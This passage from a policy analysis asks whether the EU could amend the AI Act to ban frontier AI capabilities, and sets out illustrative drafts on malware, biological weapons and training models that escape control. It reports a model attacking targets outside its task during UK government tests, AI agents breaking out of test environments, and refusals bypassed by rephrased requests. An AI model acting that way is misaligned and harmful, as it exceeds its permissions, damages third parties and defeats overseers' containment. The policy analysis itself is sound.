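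The objection is stronger in the Commission's yearly review, because the first of the Commission's two conditions for a new prohibition, harm to EU values or Charter rights, comes from recital 28. But neither condition binds Parliament or the Council. The Commission also expects to examine risks to health and safety once authorities start enforcing the Act.

### Can Article 114 carry a total ban?

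An EU law needs a legal basis, a treaty article that gives the EU the power to pass it. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which allows the EU to harmonise national rules so that the internal market works better. In several cases about tobacco, the Court of Justice has considered whether the EU can ban a product in order to improve a market.

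In 1998 Parliament and the Council banned nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship, and Germany challenged the ban in the Court of Justice (*Germany v Parliament and Council*, 2000). It argued that fewer than 5% of magazines crossed a border within the EU, and that there was almost no trade between Member States in posters, parasols and ashtrays carrying tobacco advertisements. It added that the law still allowed advertising only at the point of sale, which accounted for 2% of the industry's advertising spending. Germany concluded that the law largely abolished the trade it was supposed to promote.

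The Court annulled the directive. It held that the treaty gives the EU no general power to regulate the internal market, because the EU has only the powers that the treaties confer on it. A law must actually help remove obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition, and a ban on advertising on ashtrays did neither. In 2003, Parliament and the Council passed a narrower ban covering the press, radio and online services, and the Court upheld it in 2006.

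The Court of Justice has, however, upheld a total ban on a product. The EU prohibits the sale of tobacco for oral use, such as Swedish snus, everywhere except Sweden. Three Member States had already banned it when the EU first acted. A snus manufacturer challenged the EU ban in London, and the English court referred the case to the Court of Justice. In *Swedish Match AB and Swedish Match UK Ltd v Secretary of State* (2004), the judges found that growing public awareness of the dangers of tobacco made new and differing national restrictions likely, and that the EU could prevent those obstacles to trade by banning the product. The Court upheld the ban again in 2018, as Delhomme explains in *The Ban on Tobacco for Oral Use Upheld by the Court*.

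A ban on selling a dangerous AI capability resembles the ban on snus more than the one on ashtrays, since companies sell AI across borders. Legislators would still have to show how the ban helps the market. Predicting a patchwork of national bans would not be enough, because the AI Act leaves governments little room to restrict AI on their own. But in *Vodafone*, a 2010 case about mobile roaming charges, the Court held that the legislature may adapt an existing harmonising law when circumstances change or knowledge improves, and an amendment to the AI Act would be such an adaptation. The two prohibitions of 2026 also rest on Article 114. A developer could still challenge a capability ban through a national court, as Swedish Match did.

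A development ban is harder to base on Article 114, because a company that trains a model and keeps it to itself isn't selling anything. The closest precedent is the Court of Justice's *The Queen v. Secretary of State*, brought by British American Tobacco. The EU had limited the tar and nicotine in cigarettes and also banned factories in the Union from making stronger ones for export. The Court accepted the manufacturing ban because it prevented companies from getting around the sales rules, for instance by smuggling exported cigarettes back into the EU.

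By analogy, the EU could perhaps ban the training of a model it had already banned from sale, because someone might steal or leak the weights. The argument is weaker if selling the model would be legal, or if the real concern is that the model might escape from the laboratory. Legislators might then need Article 352 TFEU, which allows action where the treaties provide no other power but requires every government in the Council to agree.

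### Proportionality

Even with a sound legal basis, a ban must be proportionate. This means that it is suitable for its aim, that no milder measure would be equally effective, and that its burdens are not excessive. The Court gives the legislature wide discretion on matters involving political, economic and scientific judgements, and usually intervenes only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate.

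The ban on snus passed this test. The Court of Justice accepted that warning labels, technical standards and age limits would not prevent harm as well as a ban, because they would leave a harmful product on sale. It also accepted stricter treatment for snus than for chewing tobacco, a similar product, because snus was new to most national markets. Legislators could therefore ban a new AI capability before it spreads, while leaving older hacking tools legal.

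Unlike snus, an advanced AI system is beneficial in most of its uses. A model that can break into a hospital's network may also translate letters for the hospital's patients and check its accounts. A conditional ban would let the developer keep those uses while containing the dangerous one. The legislature could defend an absolute ban only if it had good evidence that no available safeguard would work, or that even one failure would be intolerable.

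Legislators could ban a capability before it caused a disaster. In 2002 the EU's Court of First Instance (now the General Court) upheld an EU ban on an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, although scientists had not proved that this use made human infections harder to treat. The court held that the EU institutions may act under scientific uncertainty, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. Under that standard, test results showing that a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus would support a ban much more strongly than an essay predicting that a future model might.

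The principle of legal certainty also requires that a company facing a fine of 7% of its turnover be able to tell in advance what the law forbids. A ban on "AI that threatens humanity" would fail this test, since two careful lawyers could give opposite advice about the same product. The Act already uses flexible terms such as "significant harm", so a capability ban need not contain a number, but it must specify the dangerous task, who could perform it with the system's help, and how much help is too much.

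### What a regulator could measure

The simplest threshold is the amount of training computation, which Chapter V already uses to identify the most capable models. The AI Office can use it to decide which models to examine, but it would be a poor test for banning them because it doesn't measure any particular danger.

A regulator could instead give the system a set of tasks, such as breaking into twenty realistic computer networks it has never seen. Models often become too capable for tests like this to measure. The research organisation METR estimates how long a task AI can complete with a 50% success rate, based on the time the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026, METR wrote in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

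A test that every leading model masters can no longer rank them, but it can still show that they all exceed a legal limit set within its range. A regulator could still test for a ban on systems that can complete eight-hour attacks after models had moved far beyond eight hours, but a ban that began at forty hours would need harder tasks. The regulator would also have to replace tasks that had leaked into training data and check whether the networks in the test were still as well defended as real ones.

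The result also depends on the software around the model. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on a test of unfamiliar puzzle environments. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view. The puzzles don't test hacking, but if the law had set a limit of 80% on this test, the model would have fallen below it with the standard software and exceeded it with the adapter.

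The law would therefore have to specify the test conditions. It could start from the 2026 wording, which refers to what users can obtain "without requiring significant technical modification". A regulator could apply this by testing a system with any tools that customers can easily add. A high score would show that the capability exists, but a low score would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the tester may have missed a better method and a developer that wants to sell its product has little reason to look for one.

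For biological weapons, the relevant measure is how much a system helps a person. Researchers can study this by giving one group of novices the AI system and another only the internet, then asking both to carry out laboratory steps with a harmless organism. This is closer to the actual danger than a written exam, but it can take months, and the developer may have released a better model by then.

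Parliament and the Council could put the forbidden capability and the limit in the Act and leave the choice of tests to the Commission. The EU's law on new drugs divides responsibility in a similar way. The Commission could replace an outdated test without new legislation, but it could not use a new test to lower the limit.

### GPT-6 Astra under two kinds of ban

The effect of a ban would depend heavily on whether it takes safeguards into account, as GPT-6 Astra shows. OpenAI classifies its models by danger under its Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version reserved the Critical level in cybersecurity for abilities such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named Astra as its first model at that level.

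OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, on 3 September 2026. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

These restrictions leave the capability in the model. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of the simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked, by compromising software those targets relied on, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

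Suppose the EU had banned the sale of AI that can break into well-defended networks without human help, unless adequate safeguards prevent misuse. OpenAI could still have sold the public version in the Union if its refusals withstood determined attempts to bypass them, but not if a few rephrased requests were enough. The testers' version would have needed different safeguards, such as identity checks, contracts and monitoring, and lawmakers would have had to specify whether those count. OpenAI also plans to widen access and loosen the restrictions over time, so it would have had to show at each stage that the remaining safeguards were adequate.

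An absolute ban would have kept both versions off the EU market, but it could easily fail to do so if legislators applied it to systems. OpenAI could say that the ban does not cover its public system because, with its filters, that system cannot carry out the attacks. An absolute ban would then work much like a conditional one. To avoid this, legislators would have to apply the ban to the underlying model and require authorities to test it with the filters off. OpenAI could then comply only by removing the ability from the model, which might also make the model worse at finding and repairing flaws in customers' software.

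The EU also could not base either ban on OpenAI's own classification. OpenAI named the level voluntarily, and said in August that it could not rule out Astra reaching it. If the label had triggered a ban, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to wait for clearer proof or choose a lower level. A legal threshold would need a public definition, an independent tester and a rule for doubtful cases.

### A ban on systems intended to produce malware

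The three drafts below are illustrations and do not come from any official proposal. The first develops the suggestion about malware that one government made during the Commission's first yearly review.

> *Illustrative draft:* placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system intended to write or spread malicious software, except to test or defend computer systems with their owner's permission;

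This is a use ban, and it would probably meet the Commission's first condition. Malware that shuts down a hospital endangers patients' lives, and the current list does not cover it. The Commission would still ask for substantial evidence, which the government's suggestion did not include.

The draft would probably fail the second condition, which requires a gap in other EU laws. The Commission has said that existing legislation seems sufficient, and selling a program designed mainly for hacking can be a crime. Supporters could reply that a prosecutor has to prove the seller's criminal intent, while a market surveillance authority could order the product's withdrawal without proving intent. That gap is real, but smaller than the one for nudification apps, whose suppliers often committed no offence.

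The wording fits Article 5 well because it relies on intended purpose, which an authority can establish from advertisements and instructions. The only other change legislators might need to make is to add a definition of malicious software to Article 3. Police in some countries hack suspects' phones, and the exclusion for national security does not cover ordinary criminal investigations, so the ban would need another exception if legislators wanted to let them continue.

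National authorities would enforce the ban against tools built on another company's model, and the AI Office would enforce it against most tools that a developer builds on its own model. Neither could enforce it against Astra or an ordinary programming assistant, because their developers intend them for lawful work.

### A ban on marketing systems that help make biological weapons

> *Illustrative draft:* the placing on the market of an AI system or general-purpose AI model that can materially help a person without specialist training to make a biological weapon, and that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it from giving such help;

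This conditional capability ban arguably meets the first condition because it would protect the right to life. The "practice" would be selling the product without safeguards. Evidence would be harder to provide, since the Commission left incidents with only a hypothetical risk out of its first review. Supporters would have to persuade the Commission that controlled tests can show a danger before it causes deaths.

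The main dispute would be over the second condition. EU law on terrorism already covers people who develop biological weapons and people who knowingly train terrorists to make them, but not a company that sells a chatbot without knowing what a particular customer plans. The Commission could say that Chapter V is enough, because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce this risk. Supporters of a ban would answer that each developer sets its own limit under Chapter V, and that smaller models can fall outside its strictest duties even if they specialise in biology.

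The draft borrows its safeguards from the 2026 prohibitions, but dangerous output is much harder to recognise than a sexual image. A biology student and a terrorist may both ask how to keep a virus alive in a laboratory. "Materially help" would have to mean more help than a person could easily get from textbooks and search engines. For "biological weapon", legislators could use the definition in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, as the ban on child sexual abuse material uses one from an earlier directive. They would also have to allow authorised testing, as the 2026 law does for child sexual abuse material through defences in national law.

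Some of the AI tools most useful for designing viruses or toxins are built for scientists, so their developers could claim the exclusion for scientific research in Article 2(6). Legislators would have to narrow the exclusion or accept that the ban would apply mainly to general chatbots. They would also need to amend the rules on enforcement and fines to cover models.

The AI Office would be the natural body to enforce such a ban, with help from its scientific panel and biosecurity experts. For the systems it already supervises, the 2026 amendment lets it order access, inspect premises in the Union and bring in outside experts.

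### A ban on training models that can escape control

> *Illustrative draft:* starting or continuing to train an AI model that the developer knows, or should know, is or will become able to copy itself to other computers and run there without permission, or otherwise to escape human control;

Unlike the malware draft, this development ban would fill a clear gap in EU law, because no EU law specifically restricts training such a model and Article 2(8) excludes it from the AI Act. It would have more trouble than the malware draft in meeting the first condition. Training does not by itself manipulate, rate or injure anyone, so the Commission might not see it as a harmful practice. Supporters could cite the 2026 incidents in which models broke out of their test environments, but those incidents would support better containment at least as strongly as a ban on training.

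The wording hardly fits Article 5, which forbids only supply and use. Legislators would have to add training to the forbidden acts, remove it from the exclusion in Article 2(8), and extend Article 2(1), which lists who must follow the Act. The draft refers to a "developer" rather than a "provider" because, under Article 3, a company is a provider only if it places its AI on the market or puts it into service. A laboratory that trains a model but does neither is not a provider.

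The test for self-copying would also need careful wording, because the draft, read literally, could ban many harmless models. A small model may fit on a laptop, and an AI agent with access to the model's files could copy them with a single standard command. Legislators could limit the ban to models that can get past realistic security measures, obtain computing power and keep running after their operators try to stop them. "Escape human control" is even vaguer and would probably need its own list of testable behaviours.

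A ban on a capability would also be hard to apply before a model is trained, because the developer cannot yet test the model and forecasts of particular skills are uncertain. Testing at intervals during training would give firmer evidence, but by the time a test finds the capability, the developer already has a model with it. A rule to stop training at that point would also need to specify whether the developer must delete the model or may store it securely.

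The AI Office would have to enforce the ban before any product existed. Its powers over general-purpose models are designed mainly for developers that supply those models, so legislators would have to give it new powers to find large training runs, inspect data centres and order training to stop. These powers would apply only inside the Union, and the ban would still not cover military laboratories.

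### The three drafts compared

Of the three illustrative drafts compared in the table, the malware ban would be the easiest to write into Article 5 but would add the least to existing law. The training ban would add the most, but it would require rewriting much of the Act and might need a different treaty basis.

| | Malware | Biological weapons | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of ban | Use ban | Conditional capability ban | Development ban |
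| Commission's first condition: harm to values or rights not on the list | Probably met, with better evidence | Met if test results count as evidence | Doubtful |
| Commission's second condition: gap in other EU laws | Probably not met | Disputed, mainly because of Chapter V | Met |
| Fit with Article 5 | Close | Partial, because it covers models and has no single recognisable output | Poor, because training is neither supply nor use |
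| Other provisions to change | Perhaps a definition in Article 3 | Article 2(6), definitions, and the rules on enforcement and fines | Article 2(1), (6) and (8), definitions, and the rules on enforcement and fines |
| Legal basis | Article 114 | Article 114 | Article 114 is doubtful, Article 352 possible |
| Enforcer | National authorities, and the AI Office for some systems | AI Office | AI Office, with new powers |

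## Who wants such a ban, and when could one come?

By early December 2026, no EU institution appears to have proposed banning a frontier capability, either in Article 5 or in any other EU law. The closest suggestion came during the first yearly review, from the government that raised a ban on AI intended for malware, but this would have banned a use rather than a capability. After AI agents broke into outside organisations in the summer of 2026, MEPs, campaigners and the Commission's own president called for tighter control of frontier AI, but they mostly asked for an international treaty, liability rules or slower development, none of which would add an entry to the Article 5 list.

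### What MEPs have asked for

Some MEPs wanted red lines for AI before these incidents. In September 2025 Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, and Sergey Lagodinsky joined Nobel laureates and AI researchers in calling for binding international rules. *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders* (Armangau, 2025) reports that the signatories wanted governments to agree by 2026 on uses of AI too harmful to allow under any circumstances. Such an agreement would ban uses of AI rather than capabilities, and would be part of international rather than EU law.

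MEPs returned to the idea of a treaty when they debated global AI governance on 22 October 2026. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Lagodinsky called for a "strategic AI restraint treaty" that would bind the United States and China. The German conservative Axel Voss proposed international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory testing before AI systems enter the market. Voss's proposal comes closest to a conditional capability ban, because a system that failed the test could presumably not be sold. Chapter V requires developers to test their most capable models, but they don't need approval to release them.

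Three weeks later Parliament adopted a resolution, mainly about AI in democracy and public administration, that also calls for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* gives the vote as 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions. Parliament needs 361 votes to ask the Commission for a new law, so a majority of this size could request a prohibition. But MEPs who want a treaty that also binds the United States and China may not want an EU-only ban. A treaty could also cover military AI and training outside Europe, which Article 5 cannot.

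Several MEPs want the Commission to bring back its proposed AI Liability Directive, which it withdrew and which would have helped people harmed by AI to claim damages. Benifei argues that fines under the AI Act punish companies without compensating victims. He and three other MEPs warn that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The Commission rejects this. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier says it can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

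The Commission's inquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic may show who is right. The inquiries raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If it does not, a ban on selling dangerous systems would not cover such incidents either, because the developers were still testing the models. Liability rules could make careless testing expensive without making it illegal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a debate about who should be responsible when a system causes harm before its release.

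The parliamentary groups that usually support the Commission president are split over AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). A capability ban would need votes from the same groups, and it would restrict companies more than liability for damage they cause would.

In spring 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos because it feared that hackers could exploit it. Thirty MEPs from several political groups then asked the Commission to revise the EU's cybersecurity rules, according to Channels TV's *EU Strikes Deal To Ban Sexualised AI Deepfakes* (2026). They sent their letter in the same week that negotiators agreed to ban sexual deepfakes, when Article 5 was open for amendment. Channels TV does not report that they asked for a ban on AI that hackers could exploit in this way.

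### Campaigners, companies and bans proposed elsewhere

PauseAI, a campaign group, has asked MEPs in Brussels to support a pause in the development of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. In PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns of a "trajectory towards a loss of control", and the MEP Ondřej Kolář says something terrible might happen unless governments regulate the pace of development. A legally binding pause would be a kind of development ban, and Article 5 is poorly suited to imposing one.

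Campaigners have got further in Britain and the United States, as Perrigo (2026) describes in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The American bill, which Sanders and Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI. Its definition covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", systems that someone could easily modify to do so, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set clear rules.

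This is an absolute capability ban combined with a development ban. Its definition would probably cause trouble under the EU principle of legal certainty, because it does not specify how many domains count as a broad range or which humans the model is compared with. A developer could argue that its model is below the limit, and a critic could argue that models already on sale exceed it.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill, which comes from the campaign group ControlAI. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law. According to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026), more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

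The EU has no equivalent bill partly because an individual MEP cannot introduce one. Sobel and Sanders could publish a draft, collect supporters and force their governments to respond. An MEP has to persuade the Commission to propose a bill, win a parliamentary majority to request one, or wait for a suitable bill to amend. The absence of a proposal in Brussels is therefore weaker evidence of a lack of interest than it would be in London or Washington.

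The heads of some companies that would have to obey a ban have called for restraint. Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged developers to slow the rate at which they make models more capable, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. None of the three asked the EU for a ban, however. Companies could abandon a voluntary slowdown, unlike a legal ban, if a competitor pulled ahead.

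### The Commission's position

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, used Amodei's phrase about pacing the frontier in her State of the Union speech on 16 September. She warned that models in development would allow hacking on an unprecedented scale and would soon be in the hands of adversaries. She also warned about models that help build more capable versions of themselves. In response, she offered to invite the leading developers for talks and promised to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and other partners on testing models. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) sums up her measures against hacking as "partnerships and a meeting".

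Her speech matters because only the Commission can propose a change to Article 5. She accepted much of the campaigners' description of the danger but presented the AI Act as a reason for confidence. Regnier calls the existing rules "fully fit for purpose". To the Commission, proposing a ban now could look like admitting that Chapter V had failed within months of its enforcement.

The Commission has also promised to reduce regulation. Von der Leyen (2026) says in *State of the Union 2026 Address* that the Commission's 12 simplification bills are cutting administrative costs by about €17 billion a year. A conditional capability ban would add costs, since companies would have to test their systems and keep evidence that the safeguards work. The promise need not rule out such a ban, because one of the simplification bills banned sexual deepfakes. But the Commission did not include that ban in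 its proposal, and it would be unlikely to add a more expensive one without strong pressure.

### Why governments prefer to wait

Most Member States saw no need to change the list when the Commission consulted them in 2025, mainly because nobody had experience of enforcing it. Enforcement has now begun, so this argument will weaken over time. Governments can still reasonably want to see whether the Commission's existing powers over frontier models work before adding new ones. But the Member States answered a year before the main incidents of 2026, and may have changed their minds since.

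Governments' resistance to the AI liability directive suggests that some would be cautious about a capability ban. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament that there had been "a big reluctance by the Council" to take the directive forward and little prospect of an agreement. He also said that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability. Governments could make the same argument against a capability ban by pointing to Chapter V of the AI Act.

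Lagodinsky, who advocates tighter rules, cited agents that escaped their test environments and increasingly sophisticated hacking as reasons to strengthen safeguards now rather than wait for more experience. This argument supports acting early, but not necessarily through a ban, since better enforcement of Chapter V might reduce the same danger sooner.

Enforcement may need more people. The New Indian Express reports that the AI Office has around 125 staff, fewer than the 140 reported before enforcement began. Benifei considers the number far too low for the risks. A new prohibition would give the office another set of difficult tests to run, so a government could sensibly want to expand the office before extending the list.

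### Competitiveness and the United States

The main economic objection is that Europe already lags behind in AI. Arba Kokalari, the Swedish centre-right MEP who helped lead the negotiations on the 2026 amendment, accused Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" because they demand more regulation while European developers fall behind American and Chinese rivals. She argues that the EU must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape the global rules.

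Companies also want stable rules. In March 2026, Parliament's committees voted 101 to 9 to back postponing the high-risk rules, and replaced the Commission's flexible timetable with fixed dates, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. Some industry lobbyists wanted to go further and pause the rules on general-purpose models until at least August 2028, so that the EU could first review how the Act affects competitiveness. These lobbyists are unlikely to welcome a new prohibition before then.

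Because most leading AI developers are American, a frontier ban might do more harm to Europeans who use their models than to European developers. Von der Leyen has said that Europe does not need to develop frontier technology to draw the greatest value from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) describes this as a major change from her position in 2025. Her strategy depends on access to other countries' models. If an absolute ban on hacking ability kept a leading model out of the EU, a German machine maker would also lose the model's help with programming and design. A conditional ban would do less damage, provided developers thought the European market was worth the cost of the safeguards.

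President Trump firmly opposes regulating AI, and EU investigations of American companies have already angered his administration. Soares and Jahangir report that US officials and some technology executives think a slowdown would give China an advantage. That argument is weaker against a ban on sales in Europe, because American developers could keep training the same models and selling them elsewhere. But they would lose revenue, and Washington might treat the ban as a trade barrier.

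The United States can also restrict the EU's access to AI models. The New Indian Express reports that the EU took months to test Mythos following US export control orders, and an EU official admits this could happen again. A regulator cannot enforce a limit on a model's capabilities without testing them. In principle the EU could require access as a condition of sale, but a developer under an American export order might then have to leave the European market. Washington has not yet faced a proposal to add a frontier ban to Article 5, so how hard it would fight one is a guess.

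### The calendar of openings

The AI Act sets several dates when the Commission must reconsider parts of the law. The table also includes the dates when the postponed high-risk rules begin to apply, because postponing them again would require a new amending bill.

| Date | Opening | Relevance to a frontier ban |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026, then every year | Assessment of Article 5 and Annex III | The Commission could identify a gap and propose a ban |
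| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin to apply | Any further delay would reopen the Act |
| By 2 August 2028 | Evaluations of Annex III's areas, the transparency duties, supervision and the AI Office's powers | They do not cover Article 5, but could lead to a bill that amends the Act |
| November 2028 to May 2029 | Decision on renewing the Commission's delegated powers | It determines whether the yearly assessment continues |
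| June 2029 | European Parliament elections | A new Parliament and Commission set new priorities |
| By 2 August 2029 | Evaluation of the whole Act | It covers Article 5 and Chapter V together |

The 2029 evaluation is the best suited to considering a frontier ban, because the Commission could compare the prohibitions with its powers over models and decide whether both are needed. But the Commission must finish it about two months after the elections, when its own term is ending, so its successor would probably have to make any proposal. If the next Commission takes office in December of the election year, as the last one did, it may not propose anything before 2030.

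The evaluations due in August 2028 also come slightly too late. Parliament normally stops passing laws in April of an election year. In 2026 it voted 209 days after the Commission's proposal. At that speed, the Commission would have to propose a ban by the end of September 2028, less than two months after the evaluations are due, for Parliament to vote in time. At the recent average of 13 months, the Commission would have to propose it before the evaluations were finished.

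No bill to amend the AI Act itself appears to be open at present. A separate omnibus on data protection, privacy and the reporting of cyber incidents is still going through the legislative process, and the Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. MEPs could perhaps use that bill to make companies report attacks by AI agents. A ban on selling AI with advanced hacking skills would be much less closely related to the bill's subject, and the chair of the responsible committee could rule the amendment inadmissible.

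A limit on AI that helps design dangerous pathogens might fit better in the Biotech Act than on the Article 5 list. The Commission proposed the Biotech Act in December 2025, and it contains measures against the misuse of biotechnology. A limit there could use the field's existing definitions and expertise, but supporters would have to act while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the text.

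### Two speeds of legislation

The 2026 amendment entered into force 250 days after the Commission proposed it. The original Act took about 39 months, from April 2021 to August 2024. If the Commission proposed a capability ban in January 2027, the ban would enter into force in September 2027 if it moved as fast as the amendment, or in April 2030 if it took as long as the original Act. If the Commission waited until January 2030, the dates would be September 2030 and April 2033.

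Both estimates leave out some of the time needed. The new bans began to apply 128 days after the amendment entered into force, so the faster case took just over a year from the proposal until the bans applied. The Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020, 14 months before it proposed the original Act. A ban on a frontier capability would be a shorter text than the Act, but it might need almost as much preparation, since officials would have to define the capability, choose a way to test for it and assess the cost of the ban.

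AI could change considerably in either period. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute estimates from METR's data that the length of task models can complete with 80% reliability, measured in human working time, doubles every 4.2 months. If this rate continued, and a model could complete one-hour tasks on the day of the proposal, its successor could complete tasks of almost four hours after 250 days. After 39 months, a successor could complete tasks of more than 600 hours, or about four months of full-time work.

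The comparison shows how easily evidence can go out of date. The incident data in the Commission's first review ended almost a year before the review was published, and at the same rate, task length would have grown roughly sevenfold in that time. Legislators should therefore be wary of writing a particular test into a regulation, or of basing a ban on what the best models could do when officials began drafting. A model may also cross the proposed limit and reach customers before the ban applies. This has arguably already happened for autonomous hacking, since OpenAI has put GPT-6 Astra in its top danger category for cybersecurity.

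The long extrapolation is very uncertain, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours and nobody knows whether the trend will last another three years. If doubling took twice as long, the growth over 39 months would be about 25-fold. Task length also doesn't measure danger. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so they reveal little about whether a model can help a novice grow a virus, and they don't measure safeguards.

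The law also does not have to double its speed every four months to keep up, because a ban on systems that lack adequate safeguards and can break into well-defended networks would still apply to a model ten times as capable. The delay matters most before the ban applies, when people may use a dangerous system lawfully or download weights that nobody can recall. During that time the Commission can still act under Chapter V.

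### Could 2026 happen again?

The ban on sexual deepfakes passed quickly because its supporters could add it to an open AI bill that had to become law before August 2026. A frontier ban has no such bill or deadline now, but both could return in 2027 if the technical standards for high-risk AI were late again. The Commission would then have to propose another postponement before 2 December 2027, and anyone opposing a ban added to that bill would again risk holding up a change that companies badly wanted.

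A government would also have to put forward a text, as Spain and France did in February 2026. No government is publicly known to have drafted a ban on a frontier capability, and the government behind the malware suggestion has not identified itself. Most MEPs who want limits on frontier AI are working towards a treaty.

The deepfake scandal produced thousands of victims with whom voters could identify. The agents' attacks in 2026 mainly harmed technology companies and happened while developers were testing the models. They prove the danger is real, but they lead more naturally to demands for secure test environments and liability than for a ban on sales. The politics would change more if a commercially available system attacked a European hospital and shut it down. Such an attack would give supporters of a ban identifiable victims and a product to ban, though legislators would be acting after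 the kind of harm that a capability ban is meant to prevent.

People only partly agree about what is right and wrong here. Hacking and developing biological weapons are crimes throughout the EU. But the same skills have legitimate uses, so hospitals, universities and security firms would have good reason to oppose a badly drafted frontier ban.

Supporters of a frontier ban also have no legal definition to borrow, because no EU law yet defines how much help with hacking or biology from an AI model is too much. The AI Office, its scientific panel and outside researchers could develop one before anyone proposes a ban, and a government could circulate a draft based on it. Neither step requires an open bill, but if both waited until a bill appeared, supporters would have little time to write a workable text.
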